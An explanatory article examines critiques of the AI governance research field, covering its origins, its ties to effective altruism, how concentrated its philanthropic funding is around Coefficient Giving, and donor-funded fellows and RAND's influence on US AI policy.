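# Critiques of who funds, frames and staffs AI governance research

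## What is the AI governance field, and what is it accused of?

AI governance means the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and is also the name of a research field. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022), who founded one of the field's first centres, uses the term descriptively for whatever arrangements exist, and normatively for the hope that they lead to good decisions, meaning ones that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive.

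The AI governance field, in the narrower sense that critics target, is the cluster of researchers, institutes, funders and fellowships working on how law, policy and institutions should steer advanced AI. Its researchers write about export controls on chips, audits of AI companies, or which treaty a government might plausibly sign. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers proposals that run from rules of thumb for good regulation to a permanent pause in development. Political scientists also study AI regulation as they would any other kind, though critics rarely have their work in mind. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for example, sets out a programme for mapping existing international arrangements and judging them by philosophical standards.

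### How the field grew

The field grew out of work at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute in the mid-2000s to study threats to human survival. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* describes the centre's remit as covering both short-term and long-term questions. In 2018 Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, known as GovAI, inside Bostrom's institute. GovAI says it succeeded earlier groups at Oxford and Yale, and that it left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019.

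In his 2018 research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe complained that governments and firms were asking for guidance while scholars gave AI governance almost no attention. His list of dangers is broader than the field's reputation suggests. It includes labour displacement, inequality and a market with only a few sellers, as well as totalitarianism and an AI race that sacrifices safety.

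The early money came largely from technology fortunes. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat 2015 as the turning point, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker spending a Facebook co-founder's wealth, started its own AI programme the next year and soon became the main funder of work on extreme AI risks. (Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit in the field, so the chapter is partly an insider's history.)

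GovAI researchers had spoken at events involving the European Commission and the US Congress by 2019, but governments paid much closer attention from 2023. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could warn about the technology. The heads of the leading AI companies also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in 2023. According to Campos and Schiff, a community that had worked mostly on technical problems turned much of its effort to policy, and a small number of experts were suddenly in great demand.

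The field is still small. A count from September 2025 came to about 490 full-time posts at 45 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety, mainly governance, policy and advocacy. The figure is rough because it rests partly on guesses about how many staff at each organisation work on the subject. It also leaves out some Chinese institutes and includes government bodies such as the European AI Office.

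### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

Much of the criticism is aimed at effective altruism (EA) rather than at the field itself. EA is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities.

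The path from there to AI often goes through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that people not yet born matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be enormously more of them if humanity survives. A small cut in the chance of extinction may therefore do more good than almost anything else a donor could fund. If advanced AI might cause extinction and few people are working on the problem, it looks like an excellent cause. Anyone who thinks AI could kill a large share of the people now alive also has reason enough to worry, even without accepting longtermism.

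EA was an early source of money and staff for the AI governance field, and the two still overlap, but they are not the same. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health gets much more of the movement's money than AI does (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the largest EA-linked grantmaker does spend heavily on global health. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, complains that people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. Counting only self-described effective altruists will therefore understate the movement's influence, while counting everyone in AI safety will overstate it.

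Most complaints about money centre on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its employees worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

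The organisation says it changed its name mainly because it now advises several donors, although Moskovitz and Tuna remain by far the largest. It adds that "Open" no longer fitted. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it stopped as it grew. The explanation does not mention effective altruism. The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that the organisation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has since said in an interview that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage".

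Coefficient looks for problems that are important, tractable and neglected, where "neglected" means that other philanthropists put little money into them. It says this approach led it to AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and it takes credit for having "jumpstarted" that field (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Two research communities contribute to AI governance, and much of the hostility is between them. "AI ethics" usually refers to scholars who study present harms (the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse or fraud). Many come from law, sociology, or science and technology studies. "AI safety" usually refers to people who worry about catastrophic risk (harm on a very large scale) and its extreme case, existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of control). Much of their work is technical.

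The 2023 pause letter made the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers more public. More than 30,000 people signed it, and a group of ethics researchers objected that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) traced the split to a factual disagreement and a moral one. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually build autonomous systems that people cannot control, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Safety researchers also tend to prioritise protecting the most people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritise the people who bear the heaviest burdens now.

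Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is a caricature, and they have a point. Both camps distrust the companies' promises, want binding rules, and back many of the same proposals, such as independent audits. AI governance includes people from both camps. A lawyer drafting audit rules, for example, may come from either one and doesn't need to resolve their dispute first.

The labels still matter because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, the boundary of a discipline affects who gets funding, who reads whom and whom politicians invite as experts. Many safety researchers define their subject as preventing harm from AI, which would plainly include harm from biased software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field often treats bias and privacy as marginal in practice, and they would prefer it to follow its own definition.

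### The charges

Eight complaints recur.

- A few donors pay for so much of the research that people in the field cannot afford to displease them, and their view of the problem becomes everyone's.
- The same donors have bought political influence, by placing sympathetic staff near lawmakers and by financing advocacy groups that look independent of one another.
- The field serves the frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general models. People and money pass between the two (Dafoe himself now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind), and critics say the research ends up lending the companies credibility or shaping rules to suit them.
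- Talk of catastrophe draws money and regulators' attention away from present harms.
- By presenting AI as a strategic contest and a potential weapon, researchers helped along its securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures.
- American and British institutions dominate. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an international body to watch for loss of control over AI, warns that drawing its money from the same places would make it an expression of "Anglophone AI safety concerns".
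- The people are too alike. Campos and Schiff relay a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and attribute it partly to one blog-centred subculture, the "rationalists", who prize quantitative reasoning.
- The field is technocratic: it leaves decisions to experts and gives the public little role. Campos and Schiff themselves call the extreme-risk community an elite-led project and contrast it with mass movements on climate or animal welfare.

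### Who makes them

The critics are not a unified group. Scholars of AI ethics, and of science and society, focus most on present harms and homogeneity. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, described effective altruism as overwhelmingly white and male and accused it of driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She was criticising the movement and its influence on AI research, not governance institutes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a less polemical study, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit group that relied heavily on trust and reputation, had outsized influence on policy and ran some risk of thinking alike.

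Researchers from the Global South, the poorer group of countries, object more to who gets to take part, and their complaint can apply to AI ethics as much as to AI safety. Socialist writers focus on funding. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists increasingly limit their concern to one another.

People inside the field make some of the same points in a different tone. Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, a platform that makes AI safety grants, suspects that the main individual donors to AI safety are heavily invested in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), he asked how badly a crash in AI company valuations would hurt the AI safety budget.

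Campaigners for a pause in AI development agree that AI is dangerous, but they think the governance field is too comfortable with the companies creating that danger. Some argue that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have strong roots in the safety community, did more than anyone to speed up AI. Williams (2026) makes a related complaint about effective altruism (EA) in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* and wants "humanists" to take over the lead.

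Opponents of AI regulation say nearly the opposite. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has called EA-linked organisations part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules. Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), published in the conservative *Stanford Review*, alleges a premeditated campaign run through political committees, charities and research nonprofits. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens safety experts to the online disinformation researchers the group has long accused of censorship. These critics also have a stake. Nolan and Forlini report that opponents of regulation now attack EA to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

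Critics use the same facts about donors and friendships to accuse the field both of protecting AI companies and of burdening them with rules. Both accusations could be true if the rules favour one company over its rivals, but someone would have to show that they do. We can't tell from the ties alone whether the research is biased, or in which direction.

### Motives, questions and answers

Much of the confusion comes from conflating three kinds of charge. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) can illustrate all three. Its acknowledgements list support for some of its authors from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Google, as well as from the US National Science Foundation and several others. GovAI hosted a discussion of the draft.

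The acknowledgements show at most a conflict of interest, a situation in which money or a personal tie could distort someone's judgement, whether or not it does. A critic who says that the authors wrote what their funders wanted to hear is making a claim about motives, and needs evidence about particular people, such as an email, a suppressed result, or a conclusion that changed after a grant.

Or the critic might say that this topic attracted funding while others did not, which could be true even if nobody behaved badly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, openly asked for projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so a sociologist studying faulty welfare-fraud software would have had little reason to apply. Testing a criticism about which questions get asked requires counting across many projects. *Real-World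 Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) did something like this for papers from AI companies and universities, and found that only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as misinformation or medical and financial uses. The academic share was 6%, which makes it hard to blame the gap on corporate incentives alone. This kind of selection can mislead even when every paper is sound, because a minister who reads a hundred good studies of one danger and none of another will probably misjudge their relative size.

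The remaining charge is that the field's answers are wrong, and a critic has to support it by addressing the answers themselves. If a paper argues that licensing large models would make catastrophe less likely, the critic must identify a false premise, a bad measurement or an omitted drawback. The author's funding is a reason to check the paper more carefully, but it is not a substitute for checking.

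## How concentrated is the field's funding, and has that narrowed its research?

By most estimates, Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety. These estimates cover a great deal of technical research as well as AI governance, so they are only a rough guide to governance funding. The totals also vary widely, mostly because people disagree about what to include.

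### Who pays

The most detailed current list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund makes grants and includes itself in the list, and it warns that many of the figures are best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1,000M |
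| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | British fund pooling over a dozen donors | not listed | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Skype's Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
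| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for several donors | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M | $40M |
| Five smaller funders | Including Schmidt Sciences and Manifund | $17M | $53M |
| Total | | $566M | $1,852M |

Coefficient's share is 72% for 2025 and 54% for 2026. The drop depends on projections, which have changed a lot. In an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Manifund expected Longview to give $350 million in 2026, a figure it got by doubling the growth in Longview's published total over the first half of the year. The current projection of $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. If either funder gives less than projected, Coefficient's share will be higher than 54%.

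The list also counts grantmakers rather than the people whose money they give away. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round. An institute that Coefficient turns down can still apply to SFF, where different people judge the applications, but nearly half the money there now also comes from him. The list also counts some money twice, since BlueDot Impact, a training organisation and one of the five smaller funders, has received $25.6 million from Coefficient.

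### Why the totals differ

Coefficient's own figures don't quite match. It says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its public database lists $324 million for 2025 under its AI fund and $85 million under a fund for general catastrophic risks. Manifund added the two to get $409 million, which may include some grants that have little to do with AI. But the database omits some very large AI grants, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation working on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

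Estimates of annual funding also depend on when multi-year grants are counted. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the technical lab Redwood Research. Counting each grant in full in the year of approval gives a much larger total for 2026 than spreading it over the years in which the grantee spends it.

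The best-known outside count is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem. Fortune (2025) reported in November her estimate that a handful of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. David Sacks cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her October 2026 tally is about $2.88 billion, of which she attributes $2.03 billion to Coefficient.

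Weiss-Blatt's total of $2.03 billion is plausible. Coefficient's stated commitments for 2024, 2025 and all of 2026 add up to roughly $1.5 billion, and the remaining half a billion could come from its AI grants between 2015 and 2023, from policy work outside the categories above, or from grants that Coefficient files under other headings. But much of this money pays for technical research, so her total doesn't measure spending on governance.

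Manifund has its own database, Trace. *Announcing Trace* reported a total of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, with grants going back to 2003. By November the total was $3.5 billion. Manifund says that AI assigned most of the labels that sort grants by cause, and that it guessed totals for funders that don't report their giving.

Other counts are much harder to defend. A report from the Bull Moose Project, an American political group, describes a network around Coefficient that has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, which quotes a New York Post article about the report, calls this deceptive. According to The Next Web, Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014 to all its causes, including global health, so it is hard to see how AI work alone could account for $5.9 billion.

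Pledges are a separate problem because institutes can't pay staff with money that has only been promised. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, much of it from the founders and staff of AI companies. The Next Web explains that this figure essentially comes from a model in which people and foundations pay out 10% a year from about $370 billion in assets. The estimate covers giving to every cause and depends on the value of AI shares.

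### How concentrated is that?

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all participants' market shares. A market with one participant scores 1, and a market with ten equal participants scores 0.1. A market that scores above 0.18 is highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines.

By Weiss-Blatt's figures, Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the total. Squaring 0.7 gives about 0.5, so its share alone puts the index at nearly three times the threshold. Other ways of counting give very different results.

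| Money counted | Coefficient's share | Coefficient's contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's tally to October 2026 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Manifund, 2025 | 72% | 0.52 |
| Manifund, expected for 2026 | 54% | 0.29 |
| 2025 figures plus an equal sum from governments (hypothetical) | 36% | 0.13 |
| Coefficient's own estimates for 2024 | 22–37% | 0.05–0.14 |

The last row needs explaining. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies a total of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, and Coefficient's $168 million would be at most 37% of that. The total and the $168 million probably don't cover the same work, since the $168 million is for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and its description doesn't mention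 policy grants. The 37% figure is therefore weak evidence that funding was diverse in 2024, especially as Coefficient wrote in the same post that it and Good Ventures held a "concentrated share".

Government money makes the biggest difference to the concentration index. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, it overtook philanthropy around 2023, after half a dozen national bodies started funding safety work. If governments only matched the $566 million that philanthropists gave in 2025, with six public bodies giving equal shares, the index for all this funding would be about 0.18, right at the American threshold.

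AI governance institutes have limited alternatives, because much of the public money is for technical research. The American programme AI Forge, for example, funds university work on how to interpret and control AI systems, and the British government's Alignment Project funds research on alignment. A Washington think tank that loses a Coefficient grant for work on export controls can't easily replace it with money from either programme. Some institutes will also hesitate to take money from a government that they advise or criticise.

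Including more foundations changes Coefficient's share only slightly. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations that includes MacArthur and Ford, announced $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education and jobs, among other things. Adding $100 million a year would lower Coefficient's expected share for 2026 from 54% to 51%.

Private funding for AI safety is highly concentrated by every estimate except the poorly matched one for 2024. Total funding, which includes government money, may not be. It is uncertain how concentrated funding is for AI governance alone, but the private figures are probably a better guide than the totals.

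### How one funder can narrow research

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. The buyer can influence what sellers produce without giving any orders, because the sellers have no other buyer. The number of rival funders matters less than whether any of them could replace the main one if it left. An institute that gets 80% of its budget from one funder gains little security from having twelve small ones as well.

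A large funder shapes research most directly by choosing its grantees. According to Manifund, Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. Coefficient also helps create organisations it thinks should exist. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organisations, and the project automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

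Coefficient has good reasons to work this way, since it believes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and its staff are short of time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff explain that they closed an open call for proposals to spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting people to fill them. But without an open call, the funder may miss projects it would never have thought of, because headhunting mostly produces projects already on its list.

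Researchers may also adjust their work to what they think the funder wants. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. Cremer wrote afterwards that senior scholars had privately warned them they could lose funding for criticising leading figures in effective altruism. She added that they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

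A colleague's warning is evidence of what people in the field believed, but not that a funder punished anyone. The following year, the movement's online forum ran a contest with cash prizes for criticism of effective altruism, which doesn't fit well with a general policy of retaliation. Entering such a contest is safer than publishing an unsolicited critique, though. And even a mistaken fear of retaliation can keep people quiet, so that the funder never hears their criticism.

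A consultant who advises large donors recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He has a stake, since he runs a fund and wants donors to back more grantmakers, and he was talking about Coefficient's grantees in general rather than AI institutes. His account is still plausible, because most organisations with one dominant customer probably ask similar questions.

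Funders sometimes act on what people say in public. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, which SFF called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF didn't describe the statements as criticism of funders, so this doesn't confirm what Cremer and Kemp heard, but other applicants will still have noticed the withdrawal.

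Honest mistakes also affect more of the field when one organisation makes most of the funding decisions. Coefficient says it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that research. Because this mistake led Coefficient to spend too little on technical safety, it does not support the complaint that funders care only about technical problems.

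### When the money stops

Dependence on a few donors is also a financial risk, as the collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed. The fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, and by August it had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and many organisations that had received grants in the previous few months had to return them.

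*Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* summarises more than 25 conversations from early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers. It reports that after one donor's failure, funding had become "even more dramatically concentrated" under Open Philanthropy, which made everybody more dependent on it. It also reports that donors had less money than before, while the number of AI safety projects worth funding had grown a lot.

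A fall in AI share prices could have a similar effect on a larger scale. Chen asked several knowledgeable people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and one suggested 10% or more. The Next Web argues that budgets for scrutinising AI would then shrink just as the case for scrutiny got stronger. One of Chen's respondents was less worried, since safety funding might matter much less if AI had stalled. That seems too relaxed, because share prices can crash when investors have paid too much, and the models would still exist afterwards.

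### Would more funders fix it?

*Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* suggests that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same amount added to Open Philanthropy. A commenter on the post asked how that could be true unless Open Philanthropy was allocating its money very badly.

The post's author replied that small improvements are worth a lot when the sums are large. If the community has $20 billion to allocate, a second funder that improves those decisions by 10% adds $2 billion in value. Grants often differ more than tenfold in cost-effectiveness, so a newcomer could do well just by finding a few excellent projects that the big funder had missed. Another commenter answered that the newcomer would have to do this consistently, and that Open Philanthropy would adjust its own giving in response. The new foundation would then pay for many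 projects that would have been funded anyway.

Having more funders also gives a bad project more chances to find a backer. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, such as publishing a method that makes dangerous models easier to build. With five funders judging independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

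The same arithmetic is also a reason to have several funders. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting an excellent project, the chance that five independent funders all reject it is only about 1%. A handful of funders who share their assessments could catch many of the harmful projects and still give unusual ideas a second chance, which seems better than either one giant foundation or a hundred small ones.

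All of this depends on the funders' mistakes being independent, but the same people move between them. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the Schmidt programme's advisory board. SFF now asks a panel of outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, a well-known organisation in the field, for non-binding opinions on controversial grants. These arrangements help funders share information, which is how they would avoid the unilateralist's curse, but they also make it more likely that all the funders will overlook the same thing.

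### What has gone unfunded?

If concentrated funding has narrowed research, there should be topics or positions that the main funder passes over and nobody else picks up. Coefficient confirms the first part, saying that Good Ventures sometimes declines grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, such as grants to conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Coefficient also says it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

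That claim comes from a pitch to new donors, and part of the advantage is the donors' independence. A right-of-centre group has more influence if its funders are visibly right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European money. But if the multiplier is roughly right, the largest donor has been leaving some of the best projects to others for reasons unrelated to their quality. Coefficient adds that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source.

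Some topics also got too little attention. In 2024, *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* called it plausible that people working on AI risk focused too much on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and too little on misuse or on AI that gives a few people enormous power. It also reported very little work on the problems that would remain if researchers solved alignment. Nuclear security was getting almost no money from the same community. The author was relaying other people's impressions and hadn't counted grants, so this is suggestive at best. It also doesn't show that funders caused the gaps, because researchers might have had the same priorities anyway.

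Other funders now cover several of these areas, according to Manifund:

- Macroscopic focuses on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems themselves.
- Germany's GTR AI Safety Fund, which launched in September 2026, includes concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on human development among its topics.
- Tallinn's priorities at SFF include speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches, which are more restrictive than much of what governance institutes propose.
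- Astralis supports work on AI safety and international cooperation in Asia, including China.

So ideas that Coefficient doesn't like can find support elsewhere, though in much smaller amounts. SFF's entire budget for 2026 is about a sixteenth of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI, and not all of SFF's money goes to AI. In 2025, about $29 million of the $34 million that SFF allocated went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The money available through Coefficient is also becoming a little less dependent on one couple. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the organization directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the amount in 2024, although this covers all causes.

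None of this shows how much Coefficient's money has changed what researchers study. Coefficient looks for people who already worry about catastrophic risk, and those people apply to Coefficient, so their research would resemble its priorities even if the money had never changed anyone's mind. Medical researchers can compare drug trials that had different sponsors but asked the same question. Such comparisons are difficult in AI governance because two institutes rarely study the same thing in the same way.

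A better test would compare organisations that narrowly won a large grant with similar ones that narrowly missed it, and track what each group published over the next few years. Coefficient would have to share its records of rejected applications. The FTX collapse allows another test that needs less cooperation. Institutes lost FTX money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research, so they can be compared with similar institutes that had other sources of income. If the institutes that replaced FTX money with Open Philanthropy grants then moved towards the topics it prioritised, and the others did not, that would be good evidence that the funder was setting the agenda.

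## Did donors buy influence over AI policy in Washington?

Nobody disputes that donors who worry about catastrophic risk have paid the salaries of people who worked on AI policy inside Congress and federal agencies. People disagree about what the donors got in return, and there is much less evidence on that.

### The Horizon fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico, brought the charge to a wide audience. It reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Funding for the first group came to nearly $3 million.

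Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees with major influence over AI rules.

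Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows shouldn't draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz has pledged to put any returns back into philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon hid the source of the money.

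Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, and didn't steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But its spokesman wouldn't say how much it had spent on them in total, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy, which left Skaggs's complaint unanswered. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

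The denial about screening is also weaker than it sounds, because Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview, so the shared interest looks more like a recruiting preference than a test of belief. Some fellows have since published essays against the catastrophic view of AI.

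Not every fellow worked on AI rules. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow mostly dealt with biotechnology, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor law. These answers are convenient for the offices, but they are a reason not to count every placement as support for the donor's agenda.

### How a funded fellowship works

A nonprofit recruits the fellow and pays the salary, while the congressional office assigns and supervises the work. After a year or two, the fellow moves on or the office offers a permanent job. According to Bordelon, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people working in Congress or the federal government.

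Offices accept because they are short of expertise. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and staff budgets are tight. Travis Moore, a former senior aide to a Democratic congressman, recalls that nobody in Congress could answer his questions when he had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. He asked a big technology company instead, which made him "deeply uncomfortable", and he later founded the TechCongress fellowship.

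Horizon joined an established practice. A second Politico report, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), described several programmes, including two run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for about 50 years.

| Programme, late 2023 | Fellows | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AAAS, main programme | More than 270 that year, in Congress and agencies | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits |
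| AAAS, AI group | 6, all in the Senate | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia |
| TechCongress | Nearly 100 since late 2015 | Foundations such as Knight and Ford, no companies |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | 2 in technology | One "presented by" Google, one by Facebook |
| Horizon | More than a dozen in AI, some at think tanks | Open Philanthropy at first, later share undisclosed |

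The AAAS group began when Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, pitched the idea at a dinner. He then asked friends who ran technology companies to contribute. AAAS and Horizon both said in their defence that funders had no say over who got the jobs or where the fellows worked. In 2023 the two programmes looked more like two sources of free staff than rival camps, since Horizon gave $150,000 to the AAAS group and two of Schumer's three allies had a fellow from each programme.

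Stretton objected to both, which is a consistent position. A company that pays for a Senate aide has a product to protect, while a foundation may only have strong opinions. But the Ford Foundation also has opinions about technology policy, and a ban on funders with policy interests would probably close most of the programmes in the table. TechCongress refuses corporate money and is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI, a narrower safeguard that Horizon could copy more easily.

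### RAND and the Biden order

The RAND Corporation is a large think tank that gets more than half its money from the federal government. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to research risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. Matheny had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

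In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, sent contacts at another philanthropic network a plan for licensing advanced AI. He asked them to keep it off the public internet and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND told Politico that the plan wasn't final.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. Days before the signing, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's work had "informed" a forthcoming White House action. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the finding in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and added that the order contained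 all six recommendations from Alstott's recent testimony to Congress.

A RAND spokesperson gave a milder account, telling Fox News in 2025 (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided technical analysis when policymakers asked for it. Both accounts could be accurate, since Matheny's staff could have written a good deal without him.

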